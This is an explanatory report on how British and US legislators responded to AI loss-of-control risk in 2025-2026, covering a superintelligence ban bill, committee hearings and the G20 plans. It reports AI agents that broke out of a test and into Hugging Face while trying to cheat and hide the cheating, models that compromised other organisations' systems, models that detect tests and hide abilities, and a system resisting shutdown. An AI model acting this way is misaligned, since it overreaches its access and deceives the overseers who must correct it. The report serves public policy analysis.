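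Written answers were similarly cautious. In December 2025, Lloyd wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament. In February 2026, an MP asked how the technology department defined loss of control. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, began his reply in March by saying that "many experts" took the possibility seriously, without attributing that view to the government.

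### Defining superintelligence by what it could do

Sobel's more direct answer to the problem of definition was to propose making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. He did so in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), where he also reminded his party of its manifesto promise. He introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 as a ten-minute rule motion (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026), a procedure that lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons, he told the Commons that superintelligent AI "would amount to a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

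The published draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do, rather than by a measure of its intelligence. A system counts as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, which the draft lists as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the same definition with "capability" in place of "capabilities", so other details may also have changed.

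This avoids arguments about whether a machine thinks or beats people at every task. It also covers some systems that most people would not call superintelligent. For example, a program that was extremely good at hacking but bad at everything else could qualify.

The draft bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so a system that could defeat the army would be illegal even if it always obeyed its makers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chaired, recommended its own ban six days later but left unclear whether it would cover such an obedient system. The draft bill also makes no exception for the state and has no procedure for lifting the ban once someone shows that superintelligence is safe.

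The draft doesn't say whether a system must be able to get past all four authorities or just one, or whether it must act by itself. Sobel's earlier proposal for a power to shut down data centres in an emergency defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The bill's definition leaves out "autonomously", so it might cover a system that is dangerous only when a hostile government uses it.

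### What the bill would do about precursors

Most of the draft is about precursors to superintelligence, because by definition the police might be unable to enforce a ban once superintelligence exists. The draft divides these precursors into three groups.

| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and, if known, why |
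| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, all without meaningful human control | Developers take set precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research with little human direction | Doing this intentionally becomes a crime |

The last row is aimed at recursive self-improvement. AI could still do research if a person had specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it sets no standard for how careful the approval of research must be. A company could perhaps comply by having an employee click "approve" on plans that nobody had read.

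An individual who developed superintelligence, or recklessly risked developing it, could get life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Inspectors could enter business premises and test systems. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

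Such penalties might make companies afraid to look for problems. Mondaq reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Anthropic might have been slower to look if its staff had risked prison. To address this, the draft requires a scheme that protects people who report accidents, provided they had taken the required precautions.

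Some of the drafting needs work. Read literally, the draft sets no penalty for the offence of ignoring the precautions. That offence is in section 13(9), but the fine is for an offence under section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment.

### Would the agents that attacked Hugging Face be illegal?

If OpenAI had developed and tested those agents in London with the draft in force, the agents would easily have counted as an AI system. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

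The agents are much less likely to count as superintelligent. In July 2026 they got past the defences of two private companies, neither of which is a relevant authority, and did little damage. A prosecutor could argue that they were also able to break into a police network, since the definition depends on what a system can do. But the prosecutor would also have to show that they could seriously damage national security by doing so. That is much harder to prove than circumvention, so on the evidence of this incident the agents would probably fall outside the definition.

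The models would clearly have a precursor skill, though, because they gained unauthorised access to computers without meaningful human direction. Having such a model would not by itself be a crime. But if OpenAI deliberately trained a model to be better at hacking, the draft bill would treat this as helping to develop superintelligence, and the people responsible could go to prison for life.

The difficult case is a company that only wanted its AI model to program better. Finding a weakness in software takes many of the same abilities as fixing one, so the company's next model might also be better at breaking into computers. A court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. The company would be guilty if it had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

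The precautions set by the Home Secretary would determine how much this restricted ordinary AI development. The rules would have to cover abilities likely to contribute to precursor skills, and programming is an obvious candidate. Depending on their strictness, the rules could stop most progress on general-purpose models in Britain or let nearly all of it continue, though the draft requires them to be proportionate to the risk.

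The assumption about London matters because the draft bill does not apply to work done wholly abroad. It would apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps took place in Britain. Google DeepMind might therefore have to comply even if it trained its models in foreign data centres. A company working entirely in California would not have to, and British customers could keep using its models, at least until one met the definition of superintelligence.

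### An international coalition and a crowded Friday

A domestic ban with these limits could push work abroad, so the draft also requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition. The agreement should provide for inspections and for measures to induce other countries to join. Britain would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting every six months and report annually to Parliament. It would also have to prepare plans for a superintelligent system appearing anywhere in the world, and rehearse them every six months.

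The draft obliges the government to seek an agreement, but not to secure one. It requires Britain to engage its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain would therefore begin building the coalition by talking to the US administration, which Neville-Jones expected to obstruct it. Sobel admitted in PoliticsHome that his bill might not deliver an agreement, but said it would force the government to face the threat.

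*AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) discusses the appeal by more than 70 MPs and peers to Andy Burnham. It argues that whether Westminster passes a ban matters less than AI regulation moving from technology policy to national security, where governments accept greater economic costs. The bill fits this argument because it gives its powers to the Home Secretary rather than the technology secretary.

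The government was considering narrower measures against national security risks instead of a ban, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Ministers had also rejected an AI kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. In late October, UK Parliament listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills for that day. The Commons usually has time to debate only the first few, and a single MP can then block any of the others by shouting "object". Because the government opposed the bill, it had almost no chance of passing its second reading that day. In early December, Britain still had no law against developing superintelligence. By then Burnham was calling for international guardrails to keep humans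 in control of AI, but not for a moratorium.

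## What happened when former employees, AI companies and officials testified to MPs in October 2026?

On the afternoon of 13 October 2026, a Commons committee questioned people who had left AI companies over safety, then four of the companies, then the officials who deal with them. Five weeks later it called for a law that would let a regulator pause the training of high-risk AI, but not for a ban on superintelligence. By the end of November the prime minister had warned MPs that AI might advance beyond human control, but he had not promised the law.

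### A resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying companies racing to build self-improving superintelligence were "gambling with our lives". According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and added that this was not a marketing stunt.

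Dame Wendy Hall had told MPs in April that AI companies "cry wolf all the time". Her suspicion applies less to Coxon, a researcher who gave up a salary by resigning, than to companies that may profit from making their products sound dangerous. But his statement is mainly evidence of what his colleagues believed, and they could be wrong.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by calling for a treaty to regulate the technology. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. LBC reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who head rival companies, supported it, though their support did not oblige any of them to slow down.

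Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That range would presumably include a ban on superintelligence, though news had come out eight days earlier that the government did not think a ban was the right approach.

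The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions that members might ask. One was whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". In November 2023, when another Commons committee questioned the prime minister's representative after the Bletchley summit, nobody had asked about extinction.

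### What the minister had told MPs in July

Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, had already questioned Narayan on 8 July, before Andy Burnham became prime minister. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, said AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models before release, and asked whether this was satisfactory.

Narayan replied that the outcome mattered more than the legal mechanism. According to the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, he said that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that it had gained this access by building an institute that companies were willing to work with. He did not know of any other country that had got the same access by passing a law. He didn't rule out putting the arrangement into law, but asked why anyone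 would replace a method that worked.

Maynard doubted that it worked. He said AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards on the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. It had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he said, because it had so little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail. He also described Britain's access as "very tenuous", which he took as a reason to be careful about changing anything, though it could equally be a reason to stop relying on the companies' goodwill.

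Maynard then read out a line from *AI Scenarios 2030*, a report that AISI and Narayan's department had helped to write: "AI could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention." Maynard asked what a proportionate response to that would be.

Narayan called the existential scenario "pretty low-probability", without giving a number, but said he took it seriously because the impact would be so high. AISI was studying loss of control and alignment for this reason. He also wanted more investment in AI and a country better able to withstand attacks. When Maynard said Britain could not stop dangerous models from coming out, Narayan agreed, saying "We cannot stop those models". He said Britain could not stop very capable models from China either, and had to prepare for the risks because it could no longer expect to contain them completely.

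Resilience is a sensible answer to hacking, since a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack, but it works much less well for the scenario Maynard had asked about, because humanity couldn't recover from extinction. Better defences might slow down an escaped AI system, but only if the system wasn't far better at breaking in than people were at keeping it out.

Earlier in the session, Narayan had praised open-source software because a child in his constituency could use it to build things on a very cheap computer. He wanted AI to offer the same opportunity. He later cited the spread of open Chinese models as a reason Britain couldn't rely on controlling AI. Both points follow from the fact that anyone can copy an open model, even if its developer later regrets releasing it.

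### Former employees on working inside the companies

The October session had three panels of about an hour each. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists four witnesses on the first:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*
- Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher who had led a 2025 experiment in which models resorted to blackmail
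- Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who had testified in Ottawa in January and had since co-founded Guidelight AI Standards
- Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI and co-founder of an organisation called Resolution

Coxon was not on the panel. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. Byrne said afterwards that the committee had heard "whistleblower warnings about the catastrophic risks that lie ahead".

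Former employees also questioned the industry's safety culture, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. They described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet.

Kokotajlo had first-hand experience of the last two. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. After a public row, OpenAI said it would not enforce such agreements.

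MPs can use testimony like this more easily than a forecast, because they can ask a company for its standard leaving agreement but can't check whether AI will kill everyone by 2030. And if employees who see a problem have good financial reasons to say nothing, outsiders can learn very little from a lack of complaints inside the company. This is true whether the problem is a biased model or one that is learning to evade its supervisors.

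People who resign over safety are not a random sample of AI researchers, and they may not know what has improved since they left. The committee sensibly addressed this by putting their evidence to the companies immediately afterwards. Members also had a House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety*, published the day before, in which Rough (2026) wrote that experts still disagreed about what the risks were, how likely they were and how best to reduce them.

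Parliamentary privilege gave the witnesses some protection, but it doesn't cover an employee who warns a regulator privately, and it may not help much if an American company sues in an American court.

### Four companies with different safety thresholds

Lord Booth-Smith appeared for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. All four dealt mainly with policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had questioned Sherman in February. Booth-Smith is a member of the House of Lords, so MPs could not have ordered him to attend.

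The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. Byrne afterwards described "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe", though he did not say which company wanted which rules.

| Subject | What the committee learned about company practice | What it then asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them | Independent checks of safety claims, which a regulator could require |
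| Incident reporting | Arrangements are fragmented | Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses |
| Withdrawing a model | Nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely | Powers to delay or prohibit release and suspend services, with stronger safeguards for irreversible releases |

A promise not to release unsafe models means little when each company defines "unsafe" for itself. Suppose one company withholds any model that can break into a well-defended network, while another withholds only models that do so without being asked. Both can keep the promise, even if the second sells a model that the first would withhold. In both cases, customers and neighbouring networks bear the risk.

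The promise also covers only release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided whether to sell them.

The four companies' disagreement about regulation undermines the idea that the industry could agree on a standard by itself, which was the most attractive alternative to legislation. The disagreement isn't scandalous, because Google DeepMind and Meta have different businesses, and a rule that suits one may be expensive for the other.

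### Officials who could not say when the government would act

Narayan had written that he looked forward to meeting the committee in October, but on 13 October the government sent officials instead. They were Henry de Zoete, a director of AISI; Cat Little, the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office, where Narayan now worked; and Alexandra Jones, a director general in the business department.

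Byrne said senior officials had admitted "that the Government has still not decided how or when it will act". They may have had no other answer to give, since civil servants can't announce a policy that ministers haven't chosen. The answer was still embarrassing, because Labour had made an election promise of binding rules more than two years earlier.

The arrangement they were defending was voluntary. In the report that followed, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but said cooperation did not guarantee that the institute would see a model before release, that a company would tell it about an incident, or that any action would follow if AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

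Narayan's defence in July had addressed access but not that last problem. Even if AISI had perfect access, its staff might find that a model was hiding its abilities in tests, and the company might think the finding was a fluke. AISI could then explain its evidence and warn ministers, but it could not block the release.

### Ten gaps and a new regulator

The business committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. The human rights committee's inquiry had taken 14 months. The business committee, which had seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, presented the report as the first of a long inquiry.

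They wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards.

| What is missing or too weak | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm and risk | Ministers decide, with technical evidence from AISI |
| Legal powers to get access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
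| Independent checks on developers' safety claims | A regulator can require them |
| Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | A regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| Safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments, repeated when a system changes materially |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory reports, including near misses |
| Power to stop unsafe development and release | A regulator can delay, prohibit or suspend |
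| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger protection before release |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and ways for people to get a remedy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The fourth gap is probably the most important for loss of control. Canada's Bill C-27 and the human rights committee's plan for prior approval would probably have missed accidents during development, but the business committee said safeguards had to apply while companies were still developing a system. A law that required this could have covered the tests in which OpenAI's agents escaped, if OpenAI had run them in Britain.

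A power to pause a test is only useful if the regulator knows that something is going wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, an official reading a report the next morning would have been far too late to prevent the break-in. Containment rules that apply before a test begins would do more. Reports of near misses would also help, since the regulator would learn which containment methods had nearly failed.

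The committee did not want AISI to become the regulator. It noted that AISI's work had depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talented staff, and wanted to protect both. A company may be more willing to discuss a worrying result with scientists who can't fine it. But a separate regulator would need enough expertise to understand AISI's advice and argue with companies that employ many more specialists.

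Under the report's scheme, ministers would have to define the harms and levels of risk that Britain won't accept, a hard decision on which the rest of the scheme depends. A regulator told to prevent "serious harm" might focus mostly on fraud, while one told to allow no more than a tiny chance of losing control of a system could block most frontier AI work. The committee thought elected politicians should make this choice, and that companies, the public and Parliament should be able to see and challenge the evidence.

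### Why the committee wanted regulation without a ban

The committee mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence in its report's summary. In the opening chapter, it lists loss of control alongside misuse, cyber-attacks and other harms that may outpace people's ability to manage them. It also cites the MI5 head's remarks, from his annual threat update on the day of the hearing, about rogue actors using AI to plan attacks and make biological weapons. In January, Lord Fairfax had quoted the same man's warning about AI systems that might evade human control.

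In 2023, the Commons committee listed the "existential challenge" last of twelve challenges. The business committee gave it less space but asked for much stronger powers, so counting mentions of extinction is a bad way to measure how seriously MPs took the underlying problem. By November 2026, MPs could justify a power to stop a test without relying on forecasts, because AI agents had already broken out of test environments and got into government systems.

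The committee thought five approaches might be necessary: targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and international agreement. It did not include a prohibition on superintelligence. The duty to prevent harm matters most for extinction risk because a developer could break it even if nobody had wanted the harm to happen, whereas criminal penalties for misuse assume that someone misused the system.

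The report's argument begins with economic growth, which helps to explain the choice. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, members calculated that AI might add between roughly £12 billion and £38 billion a year to British output and leave the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that safety rules would help Britain achieve this growth, because people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust. It also hoped Britain could sell its expertise in testing AI to the rest of the world.

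A ban on superintelligence is consistent with this, since a small business can use an AI bookkeeper without anyone building a system that outperforms all humans. But the growth argument works best as a case for safeguards on products people might buy, and it gives no particular reason to want a ban.

Jurisdiction was another difficulty. The committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. This limits the committee's own proposals too. A British regulator could suspend a service sold to British customers, but it couldn't pause a training run in Texas. Google DeepMind is the exception, at least for work it does in London, and it could complain that the law would restrict it more than its rivals.

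The report dealt mainly with what the government could do at home in the short and medium term. Alongside it, the committee asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain might promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Members also gave ministers three months to publish their objectives for the G20 and assess the options for a treaty. A worldwide ban would fit much better in that part of the inquiry, so its absence from the first report doesn't mean members had rejected it.

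The proposed regulator might prevent superintelligence even if the law doesn't mention it. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence. If nobody could show that a superintelligent system would stay under control, a strict regulator would never allow one, which is close to what Stuart Russell wanted when he compared AI with nuclear power. A more relaxed regulator might accept good test results, which would leave the whole scheme open to the problem Cohen warned about, clever systems that behave well until they have a better option. A statutory ban would depend less on how strict the regulator was, but it would need a definition of superintelligence, which was a difficulty for Sobel's bill.

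Even if ministers accepted everything, Parliament would have to pass a bill in a session that had not begun, and someone would have to set up the regulator. The regulator was unlikely to be working before 2028.

### Burnham reads out a letter

On 30 November, Burnham made his first appearance as prime minister before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. He read out parts of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which AISI had sent him over the weekend. De Zoete had appeared before Byrne's committee seven weeks earlier.

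LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the passages he chose. According to these, AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up. It was "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually do this without any human involvement. The directors believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain".

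The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also reported their judgments that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Eleven months earlier, Roman Yampolskiy had told the human rights committee that no company had published a method for keeping superintelligence under control. He thought control was impossible with any method now known. The directors made a similar but more careful point, warning that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". Their warning was harder for ministers to dismiss because it came from the government's own testers, who had examined the companies' models before release.

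In the passages Burnham read, the directors gave no probability. They described the result as "potentially significant consequences for harm", which could mean anything from a difficult year for hospitals to human extinction. Burnham spoke of "significant harm" and said that AI could be a major force for good. He didn't repeat Coxon's claim that it might kill everyone.

Some measurements supported AISI's concern. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimated doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Hacking isn't the same as AI research, so the trend doesn't show how close recursive self-improvement is, but it is a reason AISI might have become more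 worried since July, when Narayan described the existential scenario as improbable.

Burnham also had a more immediate concern, a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. If people used AI to attack the department, this was misuse rather than loss of control, but the attack made AI much easier to raise with voters.

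### Four aims for the G20

Burnham wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street set out four aims for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
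4. AI benefits the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

LBC reported the first aim as users being able to tell AI when it has gone wrong, which would be far easier to achieve because users can already do this with chatbots. Downing Street's version requires people to notice a problem that the system may be hiding and then be able to stop it. According to AISI's letter, nobody has reliable evidence that current methods could guarantee this for much more capable systems. If governments made Downing Street's version a condition of building such systems, it would work as a moratorium until someone found better methods. Burnham presented the aim as a principle and did not say what should happen to a company that could not meet it.

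The second and third aims overlap with the business committee's requests on incident reporting and independent checks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* described the second as "requiring" developers to be transparent, but no British law yet did so. Burnham was instead asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help in evaluating their models. Under this voluntary system, he had to telephone Amodei and Demis Hassabis to find out what they were seeing in their own research.

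The United States would be the hardest member of the G20 to persuade. In September, Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). AISI's American counterpart had a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

If the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete alone kept doubling every five months, it would grow about fivefold between Burnham's appearance and the Manchester summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until then, and AISI was to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

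### Did he commit to a bill?

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He said he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet but was now "extremely relieved" that he had done so. His government had put another £500 million into areas including testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattacks.

The only bill in Downing Street's announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Byrne's committee had said in October that it would judge the bill against the evidence it was hearing about AI companies.

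Downing Street described the bill as a measure to defend computers against attack. If an AI agent broke into a British water company, the company would have to report it. The description included no requirement for the agent's developer to report that it had lost control of the agent, let AISI test the next version or stop training it. Twelve days earlier, the business committee had asked for powers to require all three, but Burnham's announcement did not commit to legislating for them. The government's formal reply to the committee is due in mid-January 2027.

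## How have other national legislatures received the warning?

The US Congress matters most because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. In 2023, senators heard the warning from some of the same witnesses as committees in London and Ottawa, and talked about creating a regulator. By 2025 they were talking mainly about beating China. Congress returned to the subject of loss of control after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and Republicans were among the most worried members. By early December, it had passed no law to prevent loss of control.

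### A threat to humanity, read as a threat to jobs

On 16 May 2023 a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive; and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor known for criticising AI hype. The chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

Blumenthal later quoted an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows Blumenthal suggesting that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which the senator called "my biggest nightmare in the long term". This was a strange reading, since Altman's statement was about human survival.

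Altman didn't correct him. He talked about employment, called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said future jobs would be better. Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not unemployment and that he had never told the senators what it was. Altman replied that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him and called on the Republican Josh Hawley, who asked about elections. Altman signed the statement about extinction two weeks later.

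Altman suggested that the government might require licensing and testing for the development and release of AI models above some level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, roughly the approach Canada's Bill C-27 first took. Marcus thought human-level AI might be 50 years away but still wanted independent scientists to examine new systems before release.

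### Three experts and a gold rush

Blumenthal understood the warning much better by 25 July, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he mentions human extinction in his opening statement and describes a system that resists being turned off. He wanted an agency that would license high-risk development and fund research on countermeasures against AI that got out of control.

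Amodei spent most of his opening statement on biological weapons. He thought AI might supply the missing steps for a large attack within two to three years. He thought the danger from truly autonomous models was further off, but perhaps not much further.

Bengio talked directly about loss of control. He said the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he didn't explain the calculation or say how likely one was to begin with. Because some risk would remain, he wanted non-profit laboratories in several democracies to work on defences. He preferred several countries to one in case a government that controlled a superhuman AI stopped being democratic.

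Russell described his subject as how to keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. He recalled that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control, and compared humanity's response to sending aliens an out-of-office reply. He wanted a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself, and compulsory recalls of systems that broke the rules. A recall could put a company out of business, so he expected the threat to make developers study how their systems worked. He proposed similar red lines to the House of Lords two months later.

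Blumenthal then told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but Bengio said it could be a few years or a couple of decades. The chair was making his witnesses sound more certain than they were. In May, he had turned a warning about extinction into one about jobs.

The other senators had different worries. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, the low-paid Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing text for ChatGPT, and the supply of chips from Taiwan. His "true nightmare" was a few corporations becoming governments unto themselves. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked election material and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn said that the country singer Martina McBride had refreshed a Spotify playlist 13 times before it offered a song by a woman.

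Blumenthal did not expect a pause, because companies were rushing to profit from AI. Nobody could yet blame China for that rush. Russell, just back from a visit there, said Americans had slightly overstated the Chinese threat and that Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies of American systems.

Congress did not create Blumenthal's agency. His subcommittee heard from a panel of insiders on the subject in September 2024. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, among the witnesses.

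### Coming second becomes the catastrophe

Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, when Republicans controlled it, and testified before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. He appeared with executives from Microsoft and two companies that supply computing power. Cruz asked whether the United States was still ahead of China, and Altman said it was, though not by much. Fox Business covered Cruz's view of the race in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Witnesses in 2023 had used similar language about the possible effects of AI itself.

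Altman wanted much less from the government than in 2023, when he suggested licences for the most capable models. He now asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". According to a summary that the blogger thezvi quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. He didn't think the government needed to set standards either. Because his 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, he could have opposed a broader rule without contradicting himself.

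Some lawmakers still feared AI itself. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the race might mean "engineering our own destruction". The Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that the panel urged lawmakers to be thoughtful and well informed. Another Republican, John McGuire, worried that a military AI might refuse to allow lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion, which to a commander would also be a loss of control, even if the AI was right.

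On 4 June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The Republican chair, Andy Ogles, opened by discussing software flaws and the spread of Chinese models, and praised a new executive order that set up voluntary government access to frontier models (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

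### Congress reacts to the break-in

Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Republican Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The act would let the federal government order a company to turn off a dangerous AI system, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Congressman Lieu's office, 2026). Such an order could have helped in July, when the agents were running on OpenAI's systems, but it would do much less about a system that had already copied itself to computers nobody knew about.

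In September, after OpenAI published more about the incident and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hawley opened an investigation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes his letter to Altman, in which he noted that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to CyberScoop, he promised to investigate these claims of existential risk as well as the hack. Blumenthal wrote to Altman the next day, complaining that OpenAI had reportedly restricted an independent audit and made its newest model harder to check (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

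Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as the speakers. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that even Cruz now called the subject "scary stuff".

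Republicans disagreed about what to do. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China, while Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Democrats were divided between Sanders's ban and narrower measures such as safety reviews.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

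Hawley's subcommittee, which mainly handles disaster management, held its hearing on 30 September. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to appear, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. He called the attack on Hugging Face "an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat and hide the cheating.

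Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to MPs in London two weeks later, explained how companies could lose control without noticing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says AI already writes almost all the code at the leading companies, and gives about a 50% chance that it will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, depending on the AIs to explain what was going on.

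He gave three reasons why misbehaviour would become harder to spot:

- Models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test proves less.
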